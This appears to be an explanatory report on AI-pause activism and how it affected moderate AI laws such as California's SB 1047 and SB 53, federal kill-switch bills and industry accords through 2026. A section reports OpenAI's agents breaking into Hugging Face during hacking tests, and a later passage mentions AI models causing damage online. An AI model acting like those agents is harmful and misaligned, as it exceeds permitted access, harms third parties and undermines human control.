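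Some moderates think this underestimates the harm of asking for a pause first. In an online discussion of why more safety advocates don't support PauseAI, one argued that opponents can quote any endorsement of a pause against a smaller request and say that its supporters want to destroy America's main technological advantage. Campaigners for basic reporting rules are harder to attack this way. Another participant replied that saying a pause would be best, while admitting it wasn't politically viable, would do little harm, and that dismissing the idea entirely made other proposals look more extreme. Both could be right, since officials may react differently.

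Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause was already popular and that his group's job was to turn that support into action. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed it was safe, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't establish that, because someone who rejects unregulated development might still accept a regulated race.

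Few people have done more than express an opinion or sign a statement. More than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 statement. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says a march will be scheduled only after 100,000 people pledge to attend, because a small one could send the wrong message. In 2026, a supporter reported a total of little more than 1,000 pledges.

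### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the most detailed objection in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He accepted that vocal activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He thought this very unlikely in AI safety, because the same funders may pay for the protest movement and the policy organisations, and because MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had begun preparing people for movement-building. Opponents could therefore blame every safety organisation for a protester's mistake.

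Even the activist groups find it difficult to separate themselves from each other. PauseAI and PauseAI US are legally distinct organisations with different leaders, but a critic told PauseAI in 2026 that only a new name, not a disclaimer, would stop people from judging them together.

Leicht's own example of a good moderate group suggests that such groups can work with pause advocates and keep their credibility. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that works on narrow issues such as AI-generated child abuse material. In October 2023 Encode, then called Encode Justice, published a joint letter on AI licensing with the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause seven months earlier. That evidently didn't damage Encode's credibility with Leicht. Government officials might be less forgiving, particularly if Leicht is right that senior members of the Trump administration watch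 who funds AI safety groups and dismiss advice they can trace to the main donors.

Leicht's second objection is that a manufactured movement would discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, after populists such as Steve Bannon had campaigned against the ban. Leicht thinks the opposition carried weight because it looked spontaneous. He writes that politicians treated the 5,000 votes of committed activists as a sign of a much larger mood, rather than chasing those votes for their own sake. The activists would be weaker evidence of that mood if donors had recruited them.

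A campaigner who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk replied that no small group had the right to decide who may discuss the dangers facing his children. Leicht answered that he objected to organisations strategically building public engagement, not to the engagement itself. His argument therefore applies to a funded recruitment programme but hardly to the Australian teacher.

He also doubts that a movement could keep asking for the right thing, because AI policy depends on details that change quickly. A movement built around a GPT-4-level pause or a limit of 10²⁵ training operations would by now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. He therefore expects more popular grievances about jobs or technology companies to take over.

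PauseAI had already removed GPT-4 from its headline demand when Leicht wrote, so it can revise its position. But the new demand is more durable because it is less precise. It doesn't specify which systems are "the most powerful". Leicht is right that other grievances could take over. One of PauseAI Australia's founders estimated that about half of its recruits cared much less about extinction than about other complaints, although its volunteers try to bring every meeting with a politician back to extinction.

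The last worry is that campaigners' mistakes, such as Stop AI's arithmetic, could damage AI safety's credibility with experts. Leicht considers that credibility one of the field's two main assets, along with public support. Most people know too little about the field to tell its careful researchers from its protesters. Leicht points to the damage the field suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had funded safety work, turned out to be a fraud.

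So far, though, leading researchers have done more to make bold demands credible than to damage their own credibility by backing them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the 2025 statement. The Center for AI Safety, which had backed Senate Bill 1047, didn't distance itself from the prohibition. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

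### The argument over working as a moderate

A month before Leicht's essay, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that can't be trusted, raised a different concern about radicals. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) discusses how campaigning affects campaigners' own judgement. By moderates he meant people like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to take cheap precautions, and by radicals he meant PauseAI, MIRI and others who want costly restrictions.

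Shlegeris argues that moderates stay better informed because they address company researchers, who know the subject and notice weak arguments. He therefore has to understand the details, admit uncertainty and sometimes change his mind. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and need something attention-grabbing, and he thinks many radicals become careless as a result. But he agrees that moderates can become too friendly towards the companies, and he says that none of this proves the moderates' strategy right.

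Yudkowsky replied that moderates had been badly wrong. Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety, had published a forecast with a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, and a related report had put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. He thought people accepted such numbers because they sounded reasonable. Others pointed out that the forecast gave a wide range of dates, with about a 25 per cent chance by 2040. He had also said that the second report gave only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, but he accepted a correction that it did not.

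One participant pointed out that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. Someone can believe the danger is extreme and still ask companies for small precautions. Shlegeris is close to that position, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

Other critics thought Shlegeris's advantage came partly from choosing easier questions. Physicists get even better feedback than he does, one wrote, but that doesn't make physics the way to reduce AI risk. Another noted that he would also pick up company staff's assumptions from their feedback. As evidence that the work gets results, Shlegeris points out that companies now research AI control, his speciality, and that Google DeepMind has included it in its safety plan. A sceptic answered that the idea was so obvious that companies could have reached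 it on their own.

A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning disputed his description of radicals. The volunteer said the group's recent campaign against Google DeepMind was about specific broken promises on testing, and that the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer conceded that it was hard to get researchers at AI labs into a two-way conversation.

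The volunteer also believed that a radical flank prepares an audience for moderate persuasion, though he campaigned for a pause because he wanted one. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands had no noticeable effect of that kind. But the participants were members of the public, whereas the people Shlegeris wants to persuade already know both sides. Nobody has tested whether those people take his advice more readily after meeting a protester.

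### Where the sides really differ

Neither side defends lying, but they differ over how much a person may leave unsaid. Shlegeris speaks bluntly about AI companies in private, sometimes to large groups, and considers this an advantage of his position. Some advocates of reporting laws admit that they sacrifice some honesty by keeping their public requests separate from their real views. Whether such silence is dishonest depends on one's values. There is also a factual question of whether officials will discover the real views and stop trusting the speaker, and Leicht's account of officials tracing donors suggests that they might.

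Critics also accuse PauseAI of exaggerating some of the risks on its website. A defender replied that if such minor faults made protests backfire, studies of nonviolent protest would have detected it. One critic answered that some people won't join a group whose claims they doubt, whatever the effect on policy.

Disagreement about urgency is mostly factual, so people who care equally about human survival can value the same law very differently. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, all of it from carelessness, and that audits would prevent half of the careless cases. For that person, an audit law would remove 5 percentage points of risk. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares thinks disaster is nearly certain with current methods, whoever uses them, so an audit could at most confirm that a company was using those methods carefully.

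People who agree about the risk still disagree about partial rules. Some PauseAI sympathisers thought Senate Bill 1047 was insufficient but worth having. Others fear co-optation, in which a weak law would reassure the public and use up the political will for a stronger one. Stop AI would leave little room for compromise, because it wants the agency regulating AI to employ only people who believe the technology is impossible to control.

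PauseAI's leaders sometimes cite history to defend their ambition. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the British campaign against slavery had quickly changed public opinion about something deeply embedded in the economy. But abolition came in stages. The committee founded in 1787 aimed to end the slave trade, and Parliament did so in 1807. Slavery lasted about three decades longer. The example suggests that a movement can pursue a limited law without giving up its larger aim. It is less helpful to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, because abolition took decades.

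### Who counts as a moderate now?

In 2026 some company leaders and many laboratory employees began calling for slower development. The 2023 letter had already quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. If whether a demand is radical depends on what its audience considers legitimate, as Haines argued, then asking for a slowdown is less radical than it was in 2023.

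But a company leader who wants to slow down still expects to build more powerful systems, whereas PauseAI would forbid them until someone could guarantee their safety. The company leader now holds a middle position that hardly existed before, and a politician can support a slowdown while rejecting a treaty. This should also reduce the threat of guilt by association that Leicht describes, since opponents will find it harder to present caution as the obsession of a few protesters.

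The shift doesn't prove that the campaigns worked. The behavior of the companies' own systems could have worried their leaders and employees and also brought more people to PauseAI.

It also makes co-optation easier. Critics of mass campaigning have described how companies might set up an industry body to decide which research is safe, approve their own work and shut out competitors. PauseAI volunteers have discussed the same risk, which one of them recognised from corporate greenwashing. De Simone thinks some safety advocates are already too ready to see certain companies as the good ones, though all of them are in the same race. If he is right, the moderates will need someone willing to reject a weak industry scheme, and groups that depend on access to the companies are badly placed to do so.

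The Future of Life Institute now fits neither label. Four months after calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for what it calls "commonsense" AI safety rules in Congress and the states. A legislator considering one of those rules would be dealing with the same organisation that wants the prohibition, so the clear separation that Leicht considers necessary would not exist.

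## Have calls to pause or ban AI made AI rules easier or harder to pass?

Calls to pause or ban AI have probably had only a small effect on the rules governments adopted up to late 2026. In 2024 they gave opponents of one California bill a way to attack it, but officials who rejected or weakened AI rules mostly talked about innovation and competition with China. In 2026 a break-in by OpenAI's agents seems to have done more to bring new bills forward than any campaign.

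In each case, the questions are whether the radical demand came before the moderate measure, whether officials or opponents mentioned the radicals, whether the measure became stronger or weaker, and what else could explain the result.

### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

The Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023. On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily promised to test their systems before release and share information about risks. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic,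 harm", but none promised to slow AI development.

Each of these steps was milder than what the letter demanded and came after it, as a positive flank effect would require. But some moderate policy was already under way. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 eight days before the letter. Those products worried many people and could have prompted both the letter and the official response.

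Transformer gives most of the credit to insiders. In its account, safety advocates who worked in government or had close contact with officials helped bring about Biden's order and the British institute that tests new models. Advocates inside regulatory bodies also promoted the testing and transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The dates support this explanation for Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later.

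By then some companies were asking for rules themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress that May to regulate AI. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that many people were suspicious of his motives. Critics feared that a few large developers would get rules that suited them and kept out competitors.

The letter's most plausible contribution was to put AI safety on the political agenda, since a minister who had read about it might have been readier to listen to an adviser who wanted safety tests. It gave the moderates little bargaining power, because no government was considering a pause and so none needed to make a concession to avoid one.

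The July promises could have been co-optation, since they required little of the companies and had no legal force. But Biden strengthened the American measures about three months later by adding the reporting duty, so the promises did not immediately relieve the pressure for regulation. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the EU has since postponed some of the AI Act's duties.

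### The attack on California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, nearly 11 months after the pause letter. According to a New York Times report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. The bill had three co-sponsors. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice wanted safety rules, and Economic Security California Action wanted a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers.

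Wiener called the result a "light touch, basic safety bill". It passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, before most of the opposition had organised. According to Bustamante, he removed a proposed new state agency and a penalty for perjury on 15 August after hearing from industry. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16. Although the bill was now weaker, the Senate approved it by a smaller margin than in May, 30 to 9.

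Some opponents connected SB 1047 with the pause campaign. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* presented the bill as the work of a billionaire-backed AI safety movement that "has pushed to pause AI research". A writer at From the New World blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires", and the same outlet's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* claimed that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name".

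Others treated the limited rule as a gradual ban. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model (one that anyone can download and modify), but described it as "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Moderates fear that calls for a ban will lead people to see limited rules this way, but open-source developers would have had reason to worry about legal liability even if nobody had called for a pause.

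The most influential opponents made more ordinary arguments. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, used arbitrary thresholds, and would hold open-source developers liable for what others did with their models. She also argued that catastrophic risks were a federal matter. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that led the public campaign against the bill, wrote to Wiener that it would hinder investment and weaken American leadership. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Ng had also rejected the 2023 pause letter, but his objection to SB 1047 didn't depend on that.

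The attacks that did mention radicals focused on their donors and their belief that AI might cause human extinction. When a list circulated of supporters connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, the investor Garry Tan dismissed it as "EA just doing EA things". Opponents would have made these attacks even if nobody had asked for a pause, so the letter gave them at most one more example.

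The companies had a simpler reason to fight SB 1047. The bill squarely targeted the largest developers, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, though that covered dozens of other policies too. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content".

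### Why did Newsom veto it?

Governor Gavin Newsom was still deciding on the bill on 17 September when he said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He also mentioned "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said he shared with some of its strongest promoters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

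Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the pause letter or its signers.

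Newsom's public reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been his real ones. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, argued that nobody wanted the rules extended to smaller models and attributed the veto to donors. It named Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to the same campaign.

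Newsom said he vetoed the bill because he feared for the industry, and his critics said he was doing favours for it. Neither explanation involves the pause campaign. Newsom might still have found the bill easier to veto because opponents had associated it with doomsday predictions. Private correspondence could settle that, but nothing he said in public supports it.

### Did the vetoed bill help its successor?

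Newsom responded in two ways to the charge that he was doing nothing. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had asked leading AI experts to advise the state on regulation, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had campaigned against SB 1047. He also signed a bill that expanded the state's work on threats from AI to critical infrastructure (California Governor's Office, 2024).

Some of SB 1047's supporters responded by warning the industry that it had rejected the mildest bill it would ever see, and that people hostile to technology would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast connected with effective altruism, asked whether safety campaigners should join a "popular front" with unions and other critics of AI. This was an explicit attempt to use a radical flank, though the threat was heavier regulation rather than a ban.

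Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, urged them not to do it and suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Wiener's next proposal, Senate Bill 53, followed much of that advice. Wiener introduced it in early 2025, saying he was watching the experts' work. That June the experts recommended "targeted interventions", and he revised the bill to match their report more closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

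| | SB 1047, as supporters and opponents fought over it | SB 53, now law |
|---|---|---|
| **Main target** | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Safety plans** | Required | Required, and published online |
| **New models** | No release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A public report when the developer releases the model |
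| **Outside audits** | Yearly | None |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required |
| **Serious incidents** | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Protected |
| **Public computing cluster** | Planned | Planned |

SB 1047 helped SB 53 become law. Its passage forced Newsom to decide whether to sign it, his veto led him to convene experts, and their report gave him a reason to sign the narrower SB 53. Newsom gave nearly the same account in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), writing that he had sought "balance" by calling on experts the previous autumn. Wiener thanked him for it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025).

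This isn't a radical flank effect in the usual sense. SB 1047 was itself a moderate measure, since it let every company keep developing AI, and Senator Wiener wrote both bills. After the first was rejected, he scaled back his demands. People's memory of SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look milder, but it also was milder, partly because it dropped the audit requirement.

The fights over SB 1047 and SB 53 allow a rough test of assimilation. Pause advocates were no less visible in 2025 than in 2024. PauseAI was still campaigning, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book calling for a worldwide halt the same month Newsom signed SB 53. If the radicals' reputation had driven the opposition to SB 1047, SB 53 should have met similar opposition.

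Opposition softened with SB 53. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased with a provision that could align the law with federal rules. Some trade associations still asked for a veto. The most likely reason opposition softened is that SB 53 would cost the companies less. A report co-written by one of SB 1047's best-known critics probably also helped.

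### Industry money and the fight over state laws

The opposition a bill provokes can outlast the bill. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees. Its backers, who included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in funding to support candidates who shared their "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who did not. By the spring of 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

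The network launched two months before the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so that call can't have provoked it. The 2023 letter could have, but the donors waited more than two years after it. They acted while California was finishing SB 53 and other states were considering similar laws. In November 2025 the network named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The donors were evidently willing to fight a transparency law because they objected to the law itself.

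The campaign to override state laws also targets moderate measures. After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said "we need the federal government to lead in governing the national AI market". He complained that the California law would burden startups and entrench the biggest companies. He didn't mention a pause in the remarks Lima-Strong quotes.

Congress refused to block state AI laws in July 2025, but its members kept looking for a version that could pass. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state rules for three years. Their next version, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which the Californian bills also covered. It would also have created federal oversight. On 19 November,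 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan proposed keeping state laws that were more protective than the federal one.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who also wants federal rules, asked companies on 9 November whether they wanted the federal government to regulate them "or do you want 50 states to do it?" This kind of threat makes concessions worthwhile, but Lieu was threatening companies with 50 sets of moderate laws and didn't say that Congress might ban superintelligence if they refused to cooperate. His threat is credible because California has already passed a moderate law and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

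Critics can still use the word "pause" against more limited proposals. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, so that safety research could keep up. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, responded with *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). The group acknowledged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explicitly rejects "doomerism", but it then referred readers to its own research on why a global pause could not work, although Anthropic had asked only for the ability to pause.

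### What do the public want?

Polls show little sign that talk of a ban has turned people against regulation. Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll that used a neutral description that the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. They did so because critics considered an earlier poll, published by opponents, heavily slanted. Newsom vetoed this limited measure despite the public support.

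The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent wanted superintelligence to wait and 73 per cent favoured robust regulation of advanced AI. At least 37 per cent must therefore have favoured both. Respondents apparently didn't see the limited policy and the near-prohibition as rivals. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition, so an independent poll with the same questions would be useful.

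In Britain, 72 per cent of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in its 2023 survey. Pause groups were active during this period, but many more people also began using AI. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the campaigners helped, though it is evidence against a large backlash.

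People's reasons for fearing AI often differ from those of the campaigners. A 2025 poll by Seismic, cited by Transformer, found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its AI concerns, below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Americans who tell pollsters that AI frightens them may therefore have little interest in a superintelligence ban or a rule about catastrophic risk.

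These surveys don't compare people who have just heard a demand for a ban with people who haven't, so they can't show whether the demand makes an audit law look more reasonable. In the animal rights and climate experiments described earlier, radical demands had no significant effect on support for moderate groups, but people may react differently to a demand to ban a product they use every day.

### The data centre moratorium

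In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt the construction of data centres. The bill would have slowed AI development considerably, because companies need data centres to train and run large models. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* used the bill to argue that a radical flank would not work for AI.

Leicht's main reason is that the radical flank had no moderate counterpart. In climate policy, a moderate who rejects a ban on oil may still support a carbon tax, because moderates and radicals both want lower emissions. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman offered no milder version of the moratorium, and within hours they and others had dismissed it with words such as "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin had made a proposal on AI, but Leicht thought it seemed to address different problems.

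Leicht also expected the wrong parts of the message to spread. Support for a moratorium came from people worried about jobs, the environment, powerful companies and human extinction. He thought moderates would take up the worry about jobs, because more voters share it. If Congress did pass a pause, he expected members to want a quick success before the presidential primaries and leave the difficult international treaty for later. Investment and researchers could then move to countries without a pause, which might be less democratic.

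Leicht also predicted that politicians would find it easy to condemn the moratorium to show that their own proposals were not hostile to technology. He counted this as a failure because he was judging the pause's prospects. For an audit law, though, it would be a positive flank effect, as Gupta's model and the Austrian experiment on distancing would lead us to expect. The benefit depends on the politician having an audit law to propose, and Leicht was right that in the spring the loudest critics of the moratorium weren't proposing one in response.

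By the autumn, there were more moderate alternatives to a moratorium. Leicht himself favours transparency rules, whistleblower protection and independent testing of companies, followed by more targeted laws once governments know more. Several members of Congress were working on such bills, and some had started before Sanders proposed his moratorium. Obernolte introduced a whistleblower bill in May 2025, and a package of more than 20 earlier proposals followed in April 2026. Given this timing, Sanders's moratorium is unlikely to have inspired these bills.

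### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing how well they could hack. About 700 agents took part, according to an August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Because the attackers were OpenAI's own products, the break-in made it much harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

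Two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day. The bill applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the previous year.

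This is stronger than SB 53, and in one respect stronger than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not put a federal department in charge of shutdowns. It also resembles the "pause button" that PauseAI wants governments to build. A supporter of the pause could cite it as evidence that a bold demand changed what moderates were willing to propose.

The break-in explains the timing better. No comparable bill had followed the spring's moratorium proposal within days, and a Republican from Texas had little reason to offer Sanders's supporters anything. But two days is a short time to write such a bill. The bill also excluded incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outside customers, though the break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Its drafters had probably written most of it beforehand and chosen a moment when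 people would pay attention.

The FRONTIER Act's main provisions also predate the July break-in, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June. Neither the pause campaigns nor the break-in can fully explain work the two had begun earlier. The break-in could still help such bills pass by giving members of Congress a concrete example to cite when opponents say the risks are hypothetical, a possibility Newsom raised in 2024.

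### Three weeks in September

The next proposal to slow AI came from Anthropic. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. He committed the company to the evaluators immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

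On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced bills to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute's offices in February, so the campaigners had had a chance to lobby him in person. The bills would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That was PauseAI's limit in 2024, but the EU's AI Act uses the same number for its strictest duties, so Sanders may not have taken it from the campaign.

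Sanders defended the ban by citing the moderates' own fears. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control," he told reporters, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. A company leader's warning had made a radical demand easier to defend, which is the reverse of a radical flank effect. But the two positions were still far apart. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that OpenAI has talked of raising limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, while Sanders wants a permanent ceiling.

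Moderates were more polite about this bill than Warner and Fetterman had been about the moratorium. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously". He did not endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By distancing itself from a ban without condemning it, a group can agree that the danger is real while offering Congress something smaller, although Steinhauser didn't name a particular bill in his statement.

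Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, made a clearer moderate request that day, calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". In 2024 he was one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. Someone can oppose a state bill and still want an international agreement, but his language had become much more urgent. He said that Americans were deeply concerned about the risks, and he did not mention the ban.

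On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls. Each company would also have an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed compulsory audits, but Newsom vetoed them. The companies have now accepted audits under an accord that carries no legal penalty for ignoring it.

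The bill Sanders introduced six days before the accord probably didn't cause it. Republicans controlled Congress, and that same week Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A ban had almost no chance of passing, so neither the president nor the companies needed a voluntary code to prevent one. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* connects the companies' promise to news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been causing damage online. Amodei's essay had also made outside supervision respectable within the industry.

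The accord has most of the features of co-optation, because it is voluntary, requires little of companies, and is worded much like what moderates had asked for. Casar objected to such schemes when he introduced the ban, saying that commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk were "not how this works in any other industry". His refusal to accept them could help moderates, as long as he doesn't also reject a binding audit law.

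### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor of the ban bill, said her party should begin its new term with a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

Voters backed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but their complaints were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. These results don't show that voters want a ban on AI. A politician could satisfy those voters with cheaper power and stricter planning rules, without regulating AI models.

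A ban remains very unlikely while Trump is president, because he could veto it and an override would take two-thirds of both houses. His administration has also ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. The new majority can still hold hearings and force votes, so agenda-setting may matter more than bargaining power for the next two years.

Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January. He called it "a common sense idea" that could pass by then, and said he was drafting another bill, on testing, audits and disclosure. On 18 November House Democrats chose him as caucus chair, the fourth most senior post in their leadership. By late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee.

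Lieu's bills will be the best test so far of whether the ban campaign helps or hurts a smaller federal measure. If it helps, some members of Congress would probably start to present audits or shutdown powers as the sensible alternative to Sanders's bill, and a few who opposed SB 1047 might vote for them on that basis. If it hurts, the industry's lobbyists would probably quote Ansari's post whenever they argue against Lieu. In the remarks Broadband Breakfast reported, Lieu defended the Kill Switch Act on its own merits and did not mention the ban.

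## Do disruption and violence against AI companies change the effect?

So far, disruption and violence seem to have made little difference to moderate AI measures. Blockades of OpenAI's offices have been too small to force concessions. An April 2026 attack on the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought bad publicity to groups that want a pause, but it didn't visibly slow the more limited bills in Congress.

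### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

Most protest against AI companies is lawful. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Two members of the movement, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said, "I kicked them out." The two founded Stop AI in 2024.

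On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of it. Police said the protesters could continue their protest if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*.

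The judge then dismissed the interference charge on free speech grounds, Kaufmyn's lawyer said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She expected to serve seven days, starting on 14 August. Police have arrested several other members since 2024, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

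One of her expert witnesses was Stuart Russell, who had said the 2025 statement on superintelligence was not really a ban. Having a well-known scientist testify for the defence makes it a little harder for outsiders to tell moderates from radicals, even though testifying about AI risk doesn't mean endorsing a blockade.

Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in the autumn of 2025. A hunger strike is an extreme tactic, but the physical harm falls on the striker, so it may avoid some of the hostility that Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found towards protests that seemed harmful to others. That December he went to jail over a different protest, for allegedly breaching a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

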